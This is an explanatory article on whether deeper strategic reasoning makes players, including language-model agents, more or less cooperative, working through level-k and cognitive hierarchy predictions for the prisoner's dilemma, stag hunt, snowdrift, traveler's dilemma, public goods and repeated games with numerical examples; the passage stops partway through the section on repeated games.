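# Does deeper strategic reasoning make AI agents more or less cooperative?

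## What do reasoning depth and cooperation mean in a game?

Game theory is the branch of mathematics and economics that studies decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Any such situation is a game, and the players may be people, firms or computer programs, including the language models that researchers now study as players. Many games are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In these games, it helps a player to anticipate the other. She can ask what the other player will do, then what he expects her to do, then what he thinks she expects, and so on with no obvious stopping point. Researchers have long asked whether people who carry this reasoning further cooperate more or less, and more recently they have asked the same about AI agents. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as reasoning further and what counts as cooperating.

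### Four games from one table

The simplest mixed-motive games have two players and two actions, cooperate or defect. Both players choose at the same moment, so neither can react to the other. The game looks the same from either side, and four numbers describe it completely:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R | S |
| **You defect** | T | P |

Each entry is what "you" earn. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of experiments, defines the letters: R is the reward for joint cooperation, T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector.

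Only the order of the four numbers determines which game it is. *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno, 2018) fixes R at 2 and P at 1 and varies T and S, which makes the games easy to compare. The values of T and S below are examples from their ranges.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (R = 2, P = 1) | Best action against a cooperator | Best action against a defector |
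|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | T = 2.5, S = 0.5 | Defect | Defect |
| Snowdrift (chicken) | T > R > S > P | T = 2.5, S = 1.5 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | T = 1.5, S = 0.5 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | T = 1.5, S = 1.5 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects sit in separate cells, and each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game is older than this story. Its inventors had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the prison sentences for an audience of psychologists. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a wall of snow. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck.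 In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone, so going for the stag is a mistake only if the other hunter doesn't come. The harmony game has no conflict and is included mainly for completeness.

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what it expects the other player to do. An action is dominant if it is the best response to everything the other might do. Defection is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperation is dominant in harmony, so in a single encounter a player of either game can choose its best response without guessing what the other will do. Snowdrift and the stag hunt have no dominant action, so a player does need to guess.

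A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which nobody gains by changing their own action alone. With the numbers above, two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma earn 1 each, and one who switched alone would drop to 0.5, so mutual defection is an equilibrium, and the only one, although both would prefer the 2 they'd get from cooperating. The stag hunt has an equilibrium where both cooperate and another where both defect. In snowdrift one player cooperates and the other defects, and it can be either way round. (Both games also have an equilibrium in which the players randomise.)

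Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) point out in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* that equilibrium requires both that players respond rationally to their beliefs and that those beliefs are correct. The second requirement is more demanding, and the theories of limited reasoning discussed below drop it but keep the first.

Cooperation here means an action, whatever the motive. Someone who cooperates in a stag hunt may care about the other hunter, or may simply expect the other to cooperate and want the larger share of meat. An experimenter who sees only the payoffs and the choice can't tell which. Likewise, a language model might cooperate because it has worked out that cooperating earns a higher payoff, or because its training rewarded agreeable answers. Cooperation can also harm people outside the game. Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers'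 expense, which is collusion.

### The same dilemma in a group

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to more than two players. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) have language models play a version with four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a common project. The experimenter doubles the total in the project and splits it equally among all four players, whether or not they contributed.

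When a player contributes 100 points, they become 200, and each of the four players gets 50. The contributor loses 50 points whatever the other three do, so keeping the points is the dominant strategy. But if all four keep their points, each ends with 100, and if all four contribute, each ends with 200. A single free-rider among three contributors does best, ending with 250 (her own 100 plus a quarter of 600), while a lone contributor ends with 50.

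With n players and a multiplier m, each unit contributed returns m/n to the contributor and m to the group as a whole. If m/n is below 1 and m is above 1, the game is a social dilemma, meaning that each player is tempted by an action that leaves everyone worse off if all take it. Li and Shirado's version has m/n = 0.5. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a design from earlier experiments with people, in which four players have 20 tokens each and every token contributed returns 0.4 to each player. In this design, players can contribute some of their tokens, so the outcome is an amount instead of a yes or no.

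Researchers usually summarise play by the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player gives up some of its own payoff to benefit the group. This definition fits the stag hunt only loosely, because a player who cooperates there loses nothing if the other player also cooperates, but risks hunting alone.

### Levels of reasoning

The standard way to count steps of reasoning about others comes from a guessing game. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports experiments in which people in groups of 15 to 18 each picked a number between 0 and 100. The prize went to whoever came closest to a given fraction of the average, such as two-thirds.

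Suppose a player thinks the others will pick at random. Their average should be about 50, so she guesses two-thirds of that, 33. (Her best guess is a little lower, because her own number pulls the average down. Nagel ignores this because she saw no sign that her subjects tried to compute it.) A player who expects the others to reason that far guesses two-thirds of 33, which is 22. One more step gives 15, another gives 10, and after n steps the guess is 50 × (2/3)ⁿ. The guesses approach 0 but never reach it, and everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

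In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player acts without strategy, a level-1 player best-responds to level-0, a level-2 player best-responds to level-1, and so on. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write this rule as a⁽ᵏ⁾ = BR(a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾), where a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the action at level k and BR means "best response to". The rule doesn't define a⁽⁰⁾, so the theorist has to choose it. The usual choice is uniform random play, which in a two-action game means cooperating half the time. A different a⁽⁰⁾ can change the action at every higher level.

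Level-k players have a peculiar blind spot: each believes that everybody else stands exactly one step below. Camerer and colleagues replace this with a cognitive hierarchy, in which a player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. They assume that the levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = τᵏ e^(−τ) / k!

where f(k) is the share of players at level k and the single parameter τ (tau) is the average number of steps. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below her but doesn't realise that anyone reasons as far as she does or further. She therefore takes the shares from 0 up to k−1 and rescales them to add up to 1.

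With τ = 1.5, a value that Camerer and colleagues found to fit many games, there are one and a half times as many level-1 players as level-0 players. A level-2 player thus believes she faces 40% level-0 and 60% level-1. In the guessing game she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7, where the plain level-k rule gives 22.2. Continuing upwards:

| Level | Guess under level-k | Guess under cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5) |
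|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The values in the right-hand column level off because each new level adds a smaller group to the mixture. By level 4, an extra step hardly changes the player's belief, so her guess hardly changes either. Under plain level-k, every step replaces the whole belief, so the guess keeps changing.

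Neither model implies that a deeper player does better. The most profitable depth is one step beyond the other players. If everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 33, the winning number is about 22, so a level-2 player beats a level-5 player, who guesses 7.

### Playing more than once

In a repeated game, a player can base a choice on what the other player did before. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that researchers often add the condition 2R > T + S to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This ensures that two players can't earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

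In a finitely repeated game, the players know the number of rounds, so they can reason by backward induction, from the last round to the first. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in the last round because nothing follows it. They also defect in the second-to-last round, because their choices there can't change what happens in the last, and so on back to the first. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) gives constant defection as the only equilibrium for this reason, but adds that people in experiments quite often cooperate in every round.

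In an indefinitely repeated game, there is always some chance of another round, called the continuation probability, δ (delta). Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, had students at Purdue University play with δ = 0.75. After each round the computer rolled a four-sided die, and the game ended when it came up 4. Such a game lasts four rounds on average, but whenever it continues, the players can expect four more rounds, however many they have already played. Because they never know in advance which round will be the last, they have no final round from which to start backward induction. Economists call the influence of possible later rounds on the present choice the "shadow of the future". Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, studied it by running games of this kind alongside games of fixed length.

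A supergame strategy is a plan for the whole repeated game that covers every possible history of play. Gill and Rosokha offered their subjects ten, three of which are common in the literature. Always Defect defects in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. Grim cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. If an opponent defects only in round three, tit-for-tat and Grim both defect in round four. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperating in round five, while Grim keeps defecting.

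Gill and Rosokha define levels of reasoning over these whole plans because every player from level 1 up would defect in a single round, so one round couldn't distinguish those levels. Their level-0 player picks one of the ten plans at random, and the level-1 player chooses a plan that does as well as possible, or close to it, against level-0 players.

Even a subject's whole plan may not show her level of reasoning. She might choose Always Defect because she expects opponents to pick plans at random, which is level 1 reasoning, or because she expects them to choose Always Defect themselves, which is level 2. Gill and Rosokha therefore asked their subjects what they believed as well as what they wanted to play.

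### What "deeper" can mean

Deeper reasoning can mean a higher level, which is the number of steps a player takes in reasoning about what other players think. Psychologists count something close to this as orders of theory of mind, the number of nested beliefs a person tracks, as in "she thinks that I think". Deeper reasoning can also mean more thinking before a choice, measured in time for people and in tokens (words and pieces of words) for language models. The limit or minimum that a researcher sets on the tokens a model produces before answering is its reasoning budget. Developers train a reasoning model to write out a long chain of reasoning steps before it answers. A third meaning is greater general ability, which Gill and Rosokha measure in people with an 11-item test of visual patterns. The nearest equivalent for language models is perhaps size, which Teo varies from half a billion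 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

In people these tend to go together. Gill and Rosokha's higher scorers were more likely to qualify as level 2 than as level 1, and they cite two earlier studies in which higher-level players thought for longer. But a correlation among students may not hold for a machine, which can think for longer without reaching a higher level. Li and Shirado describe a trial in which a model worked through the public goods game in five steps: it clarified the objective, analysed the consequences of cooperating, analysed those of defecting, compared the two, and considered uncertainty in light of its own interest. None of these steps is explicitly about what the other three players might be thinking. A level-2 thought can also be as short as "they'll say 33, so I'll say 22".

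A language model writes out its reasoning and then acts, so its reasoning depth can be estimated in two ways. Zhang and Sarkar estimate one depth from the written reasoning and another from the move, then check whether they match. A model may describe more steps than its move reflects, or make a move that fits a depth missing from its written reasoning.

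## What does theory predict when players reason one step further in a single encounter?

In each of the four two-action games, a player needs to know only one thing about the other player, which is how likely he is to cooperate. Call this chance c. If she cooperates, she can expect cR + (1 − c)S. If she defects, she can expect cT + (1 − c)P. Cooperating pays more when

(1 − c)(S − P) > c(T − R)

The left side is what she gains by cooperating against a defector, and the right side is what she gains by defecting against a cooperator, each multiplied by the chance of meeting that kind of player. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues use an equivalent rule to work out what a player at each level does in each game. An extra step of reasoning changes only c, not the four payoffs, so it can change her choice only in games where that choice depends on c.

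### Games in which the first step decides everything

In the prisoner's dilemma, S − P is negative and T − R is positive, so the inequality fails for every c. This section uses R = 2 and P = 1 unless stated otherwise. If T = 2.5 and S = 0.5, a level-1 player, who believes the other cooperates half the time, expects to earn 1.25 by cooperating and 1.75 by defecting. A level-2 player believes the other will defect, so she expects 0.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defecting is better by 0.5 in both cases, and every level from 1 up defects. In the harmony game the signs are reversed, and every level from 1 up cooperates.

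In the stag hunt, the right choice does depend on c. A level-1 player expects c = 0.5, so she cooperates if S > T − 1. Suppose T = 1.5 and S = 0.8. Hunting the stag then earns her 1.4 on average and hunting the hare earns 1.25, so she cooperates. A level-2 player in a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 expects 40% random players and 60% level-1 players, which makes c = 0.8. She expects 1.76 from the stag and 1.4 from the hare, so she also cooperates, and by a wider margin. Each further level adds more cooperators to the expected mixture, so the advantage of cooperating never shrinks.

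If S drops to 0.2, the same process leads to defection. The level-1 player expects 1.1 from cooperating and 1.25 from defecting, so she defects. The level-2 player expects c = 0.2 and defects by a wider margin, as does everyone at higher levels. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues prove that this holds whatever mixture of lower levels the players assume. More reasoning in a stag hunt makes players more certain of the level-1 choice, even when they would all earn more by cooperating.

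The number of players can change level 1's choice. Camerer and colleagues analyse a stag hunt that pays 1 to each player if everyone hunts the stag, 0 to a player who hunts it when somebody else doesn't, and x to a player who hunts a hare. A level-1 player assumes that the others choose at random. With two players, she sees a one-half chance that the other will join her, so she hunts the stag if x is below 0.5. With three, she sees only a one-quarter chance that both others will, so x must be below 0.25. At x = 0.4, players at every level from 1 up therefore cooperate in pairs but not in groups of three.

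*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of such theories, applies the same analysis to bank runs. An investor who leaves $10 in a bank makes $1 if the bank survives and loses the $10 if it fails, while one who withdraws today breaks even. Suppose there are two investors and the bank fails if either withdraws. A level-1 investor expects to lose $4.50 on average by staying, so she withdraws. A level-2 investor expects the other to withdraw, so she withdraws too.

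### Snowdrift, where each step can reverse the last

In snowdrift both S − P and T − R are positive, and a player wants to do the opposite of what she expects. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues reduce the rule to a single number,

m = (S − 1) / (T − 2)

and a player cooperates when m is greater than c/(1 − c). The top of the fraction is what she gains by shovelling when the other driver won't. The bottom is what she gains by staying in the car when he will.

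If T = 2.5 and S = 1.3, then m = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and she is indifferent when c/(1 − c) = 0.6, or c = 0.375. She cooperates when she expects less than 37.5% cooperation and defects when she expects more. The game's mixed equilibrium is also at 37.5%, because if everybody cooperates with that probability, nobody can do better by changing.

| Level | Expected c, level-k | Action | Expected c, cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5) | Action |
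|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Defect | 0.5 | Defect |
| 2 | 0 | Cooperate | 0.2 | Cooperate |
| 3 | 1 | Defect | 0.448 | Defect |
| 4 | 0 | Cooperate | 0.388 | Defect |
| 5 | 1 | Defect | 0.369 | Cooperate |
| 6 | 0 | Cooperate | 0.378 | Defect |

Under plain level-k, each player is certain what the other will do and does the opposite, so the actions alternate forever.

The cognitive hierarchy column depends on the relative number of players at each level. With τ = 1.5, levels 0 to 5 are in the proportions 1, 1.5, 1.125, 0.5625, 0.211 and 0.063. Half of the level-0 players cooperate, so they contribute 0.5 to the total for cooperators.

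- Level 2 sees 0.5 cooperators out of 2.5, or 0.2, and cooperates.
- Level 3 also sees the level-2 cooperators. That makes 1.625 out of 3.625, or 0.448, and she defects.
- Level 4 adds the level-3 defectors to the total, giving 1.625 out of 4.188, or 0.388. This is still above 0.375, so she defects as well.
- Level 5 adds more defectors. She gets 1.625 out of 4.398, or 0.369, and cooperates.
- Level 6 adds the few level-5 cooperators and gets 1.688 out of 4.462, or 0.378. She defects.

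After that, the new groups are too small to change the expected c much, so it settles at about 0.377, just above the threshold, and every player at level 6 or higher defects.

The swings in c shrink for the same reason the guesses levelled off in the guessing game. Level 2 makes up 31% of the opponents a level-3 player expects, but level 5 makes up only 1.4% of those a level-6 player expects. Camerer and colleagues show that the beliefs of neighbouring levels converge like this in any game, so at high levels another step of thinking does not raise a player's payoff. They count this in favour of their model. Under plain level-k, by contrast, a level-6 player is certain she faces a level-5 player, although hardly any exist.

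Choices can still alternate from one level to the next when players believe they face a mixture of levels. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also consider players who give the most weight to the level just below them, half as much to the level below that, and so on. In the same snowdrift game, these players expect a c of 0.5, 0.17, 0.64, 0.30, 0.66 and 0.33 at levels 1 to 6, and their choices alternate just as those of level-k players do. The level just below always has more than half the weight, so its choice always decides the next level's choice.

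Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues prove two symmetries that hold whatever mixture the players assume. First, m alone determines how a player at each level acts. The game with T = 2.25 and S = 1.15 has the same m = 0.6 as the game with T = 2.5 and S = 1.3, so players at every level act the same in both, though their payoffs differ. Second, a player who cooperates in a game with a given m defects in a game with 1/m, and the reverse. With T = 2.3 and S = 1.5, m is 1/0.6, and the cognitive hierarchy actions are C, D, C, C, D, C. The step from level 1 to level 2 raises cooperation in one game and lowers it in the other, so the effect of an extra step depends on the game, even within snowdrift.

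The plain level-k model makes less use of the payoffs, because only whether m is above or below 1 matters. That determines what level 1 does, and the choices alternate with each higher level. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* describes this as a drawback in a related game, where two firms decide whether to enter a market with room for one. Levels 1 and 3 enter and levels 2 and 4 stay out however large the prize is, although real behaviour often changes with its size.

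The swings between cooperation and defection also depend on each player believing that nobody else reasons as far as she does. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (Levin and Zhang, 2022) relaxes this assumption. Its player believes that her opponent is naive with probability λ and otherwise reasons just as she does, so she settles on a probability of cooperating instead of going back and forth. In the paper's version of chicken, each player cooperates a third of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and a naive player cooperates half the time. If λ is above two-thirds, the player defects, as a level-1 player would. If λ is one-half, she cooperates one time in six in the solution that treats both players alike. She then expects her opponent to cooperate a third of the time (half of 50% plus half of 16.7%), which leaves her indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

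A player's payoff depends on the other player's reasoning level as well as their own. With T = 2.5 and S = 1.3, two level-1 drivers both stay in their cars and get 1 each. When a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, the level-2 driver shovels and gets 1.3, while the level-1 driver stays in the car and gets 2.5. Two level-2 drivers each wrongly expect the other to stay in the car, so both shovel and get 2 each, the highest combined payoff of the three pairings.

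### The traveler's dilemma, a slow way down

In the traveler's dilemma, players have many possible actions, so cooperation can decline gradually from one level of reasoning to the next, which it can't do in a game with only two actions. An airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner separately to name a value from $2 to $100. If the values differ, the airline pays both owners the lower one, adding $2 for the owner who named it and subtracting $2 for the other. If the values match, each owner gets that amount. High claims are cooperative because two owners who both claim $100 get $100 each.

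Against a claim of $100, a claim of $99 earns $101. Tong (2020) shows in *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* that if level-0 players claim the maximum, a level-k player claims the maximum minus k. Two players at the same level therefore each earn a dollar less for every step they add, until at level 98 both claim $2, the only Nash equilibrium. Further reasoning never restores cooperation, because the best response to any claim above $2 is a lower claim.

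In a cognitive hierarchy model, undercutting stops almost immediately. Lowering a claim from $98 to $97 gains a dollar against players who claim $98 and loses a dollar against everyone who claims more, so it pays only if over half of the others claim $98. With τ = 1.5, that share never exceeds half, and every level from 2 up claims $98. In general, undercutting a claim that nobody has yet undercut pays only if the share of players making that claim exceeds one divided by the penalty. A larger penalty therefore leads to more undercutting.

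Real players mostly make high claims when the penalty is small. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) describes a contest in which game theorists submitted strategies for the $2 version. They typically claimed far more than $2. The claim that did best against all the others was $97, which earned $85.09 on average. A level-3 player would also choose $97 if level 0 claims $100.

The size of the penalty strongly affects what people claim. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) recounts an experiment by Goeree and Holt with claims from 180 to 300. Most people claimed about 180 when the penalty was 180 and about 300 when it was 5. A level-1 player who expects the others to claim the maximum would choose 299 in both cases. A level-1 player who expects random claims would choose 290 or 291 with the small penalty and 180 with the large one, which is much closer to what people did. So the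 player's assumption about the others' claims explains more of this result than the number of reasoning steps does.

### What the least strategic player does

Random play at level 0 is mainly a convenient assumption. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* points out that level-0 players need not exist. Level 0 may exist only in a level-1 player's beliefs about the others, and in a level-2 player's beliefs about those beliefs. To show which games are sensitive to the choice of level 0, the table gives the actions of levels 1, 2 and 3 under plain level-k for three kinds of level-0 player.

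| Game | Level 0 random | Level 0 cooperates | Level 0 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | D, D, D | D, D, D | D, D, D |
| Harmony | C, C, C | C, C, C | C, C, C |
| Stag hunt, T = 1.5, S = 0.8 | C, C, C | C, C, C | D, D, D |
| Stag hunt, T = 1.5, S = 0.2 | D, D, D | C, C, C | D, D, D |
| Snowdrift, T = 2.5, S = 1.3 | D, C, D | D, C, D | C, D, C |
| Snowdrift, T = 2.3, S = 1.5 | C, D, C | D, C, D | C, D, C |

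In the stag hunt with S = 0.2, every higher level defects if level 0 plays randomly but cooperates if level 0 cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma and harmony, level 0 doesn't affect how higher levels play and only sets the starting rate of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation falls to zero at level 1, from 100% if level 0 cooperates or from 50% if it plays randomly.

The cognitive hierarchy is just as sensitive to how level 0 plays. In the snowdrift game with m = 0.6, making level 0 cooperative reverses the actions of levels 2 to 5. The sequence for levels 1 to 6 changes from D, C, D, D, C, D to D, D, C, C, D, D.

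People don't seem to share one starting point. In *Anchors of strategic reasoning in the traveler's dilemma*, Tong and Freeman (2021) tried to identify where people start by varying the permitted range of claims and the penalty. Sixty people at Simon Fraser University played 30 rounds without seeing any results between rounds. Tong reports that 21% of the claims were exactly at the top of the range, 19% exactly at the bottom and 6% exactly in the middle. The researchers then classified each person by the model that fitted best. They classified 40% as non-strategic, most of whom claimed the top or the middle, and 27% as playing the equilibrium. The remaining 20 people reasoned a limited number of steps, 11 of them starting from the top, 8 from the middle and 1 from random play.

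The sample is small and, as Tong acknowledges, someone who always claims the minimum may be following a rule of thumb rather than an equilibrium argument. The result is also hard to reconcile with the effect of the penalty. On a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed claim) to 1 (the highest), the average claim was about 0.6 with a penalty of 5 and 0.48 with a penalty of 20. Level-k players who start from the top or the middle would claim the same amount under both penalties. Perhaps people make fewer errors when errors cost more, which several of the study's models allow for.

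A wrong assumption about level 0 can badly distort an estimate of a player's reasoning depth. When claims can range from 20 to 120, a claim of 69 is one step down if level-0 players are assumed to claim the midpoint, 70, but 51 steps down if they are assumed to claim the maximum, 120.

### Which experiments could show a swing

Zhang and Sarkar state that a game can reveal how far a player reasons only if each level, up to the highest of interest, leads to a different action. A game with two actions can therefore separate at most two levels. Zhang and Sarkar also note that when the possible actions are whole numbers within fixed limits, repeated best responses must end either at a fixed point or in a cycle. The prisoner's dilemma reaches its fixed point after one step. In snowdrift, level-k reasoning alternates between the two actions, so a researcher can see cooperation change from one level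 to the next but can't tell level 1 from level 3.

Players in the linear public goods game can choose among many contributions, but giving nothing still earns a player the most. In the design where each token returns 0.4 to its contributor, she loses 0.6 on every token she gives, whatever the others do. A level 0 player might give 10 of her 20 tokens on average, while players at level 1 and above give none. In a single round of this game or of the prisoner's dilemma, theory therefore predicts that cooperation drops from level 0 to level 1 and then stays the same. An experimenter who finds less cooperation after more thinking has found, at most, that first drop. The result is not evidence of what a second or third step does in a game where those steps matter. The same limit applies to tests of language models in single encounters, and repeated games need their own analysis.

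Averages over a group can mislead in another way. Suppose the members of a population differ in depth according to the Poisson distribution, and the average number of steps rises. The cognitive hierarchy then predicts these overall cooperation rates:

| Average steps (τ) | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt (T = 1.5, S = 0.8) | Snowdrift (T = 2.5, S = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.3% | 69.7% | 37.9% |
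| 1.5 | 11.2% | 88.8% | 37.7% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 37.5% |

The prisoner's dilemma column falls smoothly only because fewer people remain at level 0, since no individual changes her action after level 1. A gradual decline in group data is therefore not evidence that people are taking more and more steps of reasoning.

In the snowdrift column, average cooperation hardly changes, although individual levels keep reversing. When the levels below cooperate too little, the next level cooperates, and when they cooperate too much, it defects. To see these reversals, a researcher would have to sort players by level or move the same player from one level to the next. Comparing average cooperation between shallow and deep groups would show almost no difference.

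Something similar happens with real people in market entry games, where many players decide at once whether to enter a market with limited room. Camerer and colleagues report that the number who enter usually tracks the room available, even without communication, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said looked like magic. Their model reproduces both this pattern and the errors people make, with too many entering small markets and too few entering large ones. They attribute those errors to level-0 players, who enter half the time whatever the market's size. Level-0 players also limit how closely cooperation in snowdrift can approach its equilibrium. With τ = 1.5, level-0 players alone bring cooperation to 11%. If m is below about 0.126, this already exceeds the equilibrium share, so every higher level defects and the swings disappear.

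The average also stays steady only if players estimate roughly correctly how many others are at each lower level. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated 1,000 players who knew only their own latest two payoffs. A player whose payoff had just fallen might move up or down a level, or revise her guess about the average depth. When players assumed a Poisson mixture of levels, almost all ended up defecting in most snowdrift games with m below 1. When they gave the most weight to the levels nearest their own, cooperation stayed at intermediate values almost everywhere. The final spread of levels was much the same under both assumptions, so players' beliefs about others' depth mattered more than how deeply they actually reasoned.

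### If players care about each other

One objection is that people care what the other player gets. If they do, the amounts of money in the table are not the payoffs they act on, and the game may not be a prisoner's dilemma.

The rule at the start of this section works for any four payoffs, so it still applies when each player values an outcome at her own money plus w times the other player's. Joint cooperation is then worth R + wR to her, exploiting a cooperator T + wS, being exploited S + wT, and mutual defection P + wP. The table applies the rule to two prisoner's dilemmas, assuming that level-0 players choose at random and all players have the same w.

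| Money payoffs | w | Game after the adjustment | Levels 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2.5, S = 0.8 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | D, D, D |
| T = 2.5, S = 0.8 | 0.2 | Snowdrift | D, C, D |
| T = 2.5, S = 0.8 | 0.5 | Harmony | C, C, C |
| T = 2.2, S = 0.3 | 0.2 | Stag hunt | D, D, D |
| T = 2.2, S = 0.3 | 0.4 | Stag hunt | C, C, C |

The objection is right that what the experimenter calls a prisoner's dilemma may not be one for the players. A fairly modest concern for the other player can produce swings in cooperation. It can also turn the game into a stag hunt, where the outcome depends on the first step of reasoning. Levin and Zhang mention a player with stag hunt preferences from older work on repeated games, who prefers joint cooperation to exploiting a cooperator.

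But cooperation swings back and forth between levels only if more than one player cares about others. Suppose a player has w = 0.2 in the game with T = 2.5 and S = 0.8, but believes that everyone else is selfish. At level 1 she defects because she expects random play. From level 2 up she expects mostly defectors and always cooperates, because the other player's gain now matters more to her than her small loss.

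The result is more robust in the linear public goods game. Contributing a token lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the other three players' combined payoff by 1.2, so she gives everything if w, the weight she puts on their payoffs, is above one-half and nothing if it is below. Her choice still doesn't depend on what the others contribute. Simple concern for others can therefore turn the single drop in contributions into a single rise, but it can't make contributions swing as reasoning deepens. A player who wants to match what others give is different, because her choice does depend on what she expects them to give.

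The objection doesn't undermine the step-by-step logic, but it makes the theory harder to test. Levin and Zhang note that models based on mistaken beliefs, including their own, can't explain why anyone departs from a dominant strategy. If people who clearly reason about each other still cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, the cause must be their preferences, confusion or habit. But a researcher who can choose w after seeing the results can explain almost any pattern. One remedy is to measure w separately, for instance by asking each player to divide money with someone who has no say in the division. Players don't need to predict what anyone else will do, so depth of reasoning can't affect their choice.

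## How does the prediction change when the game is repeated?

In a single prisoner's dilemma, only the first step of reasoning matters. When the game is repeated, a second or third step can change what a player does. If she defects in one round, the other player may stop cooperating in the next, so her best plan depends on how he will react.

### Ten rounds with a known end

Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and both players know there will be ten rounds. The level-0 player follows Grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. A level-1 player who always cooperates with Grim earns 30. If she defects only in round 10, the level-0 player has no later round in which to punish her, and she earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Defecting from round 9 onwards earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30, so she defects only in the last round.

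A level-2 player expects her opponent to defect in round 10. She earns 9 × 3 + 1 = 28 if she also waits until round 10 to defect, 30 if she starts in round 9, and 28 if she starts in round 8, so she starts in round 9. Each higher level starts defecting one round earlier, so level k first defects in round 11 − k.

| Level | First defects in round | Rounds of cooperation between two players of this level | Each of them earns | Earns against Grim |
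|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Grim) | never | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 28 | 32 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 26 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 28 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Two players of equal level cooperate for one fewer round with each step of reasoning they add, much as equal players in the traveler's dilemma lose a dollar per step. Too much depth also lowers a player's payoff against a shallow opponent. Against Grim, the level-10 player gets 14, less than half of what the level-1 player gets.

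In *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games*, Ho and Su (2010) derive the same sequence with tit-for-tat as level 0. The result depends on level 0 reacting to defection. If level 0 always cooperated, or flipped a coin in each round, defecting would not affect its later moves, so a level-1 player would defect in all ten rounds. Ho and Su justify their choice by arguing that a group that follows tit-for-tat earns as much as possible and that nobody can keep exploiting a player who follows it.

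The steady decline also depends on each player being certain that her opponent is exactly one level below her. In a cognitive hierarchy, she expects a mixture of lower levels. Starting to defect one round earlier gains her 2 points against opponents who would have started in the same round as she did, and loses her 2 against those who would have cooperated for longer. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 60% level-1 players and 40% Grim players, so she starts in round 9. No higher level starts earlier, because a player would start in round 8 only if she believed that more than half of her opponents start in round 9, and levels 2 and up never make up more than about 44% of the mixture. Every player from level 2 up therefore cooperates for eight rounds out of ten. With τ = 3, some higher levels start earlier, but none before round 7.

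In Ho and Su's model, a player's level reflects what she expects rather than what she can work out. She could follow any rule in the sequence, and she picks the one that does best against the levels she thinks others use. If she plays the whole ten-round game many times with different opponents, she moves to a higher level when they defect earlier than she expected. Level 1 disappears first, then level 2, each taking about twice as long as the one before, until everyone defects from the first round. So when cooperation declines with experience, players may only have learned what to expect, without thinking any harder.

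### Backward induction and the value of a doubt

This sequence reaches backward induction if the number of steps is unlimited. Ho and Su point out that a level-k player follows backward induction in any game of k rounds or fewer. Two level-3 players defect throughout a three-round game but cooperate in 97 rounds of a hundred-round game. An experimenter who saw only these cooperation rates might mistakenly think they came from different kinds of players.

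*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that the game's parameters significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start. If people carried backward induction all the way through, the payoffs would make no difference.

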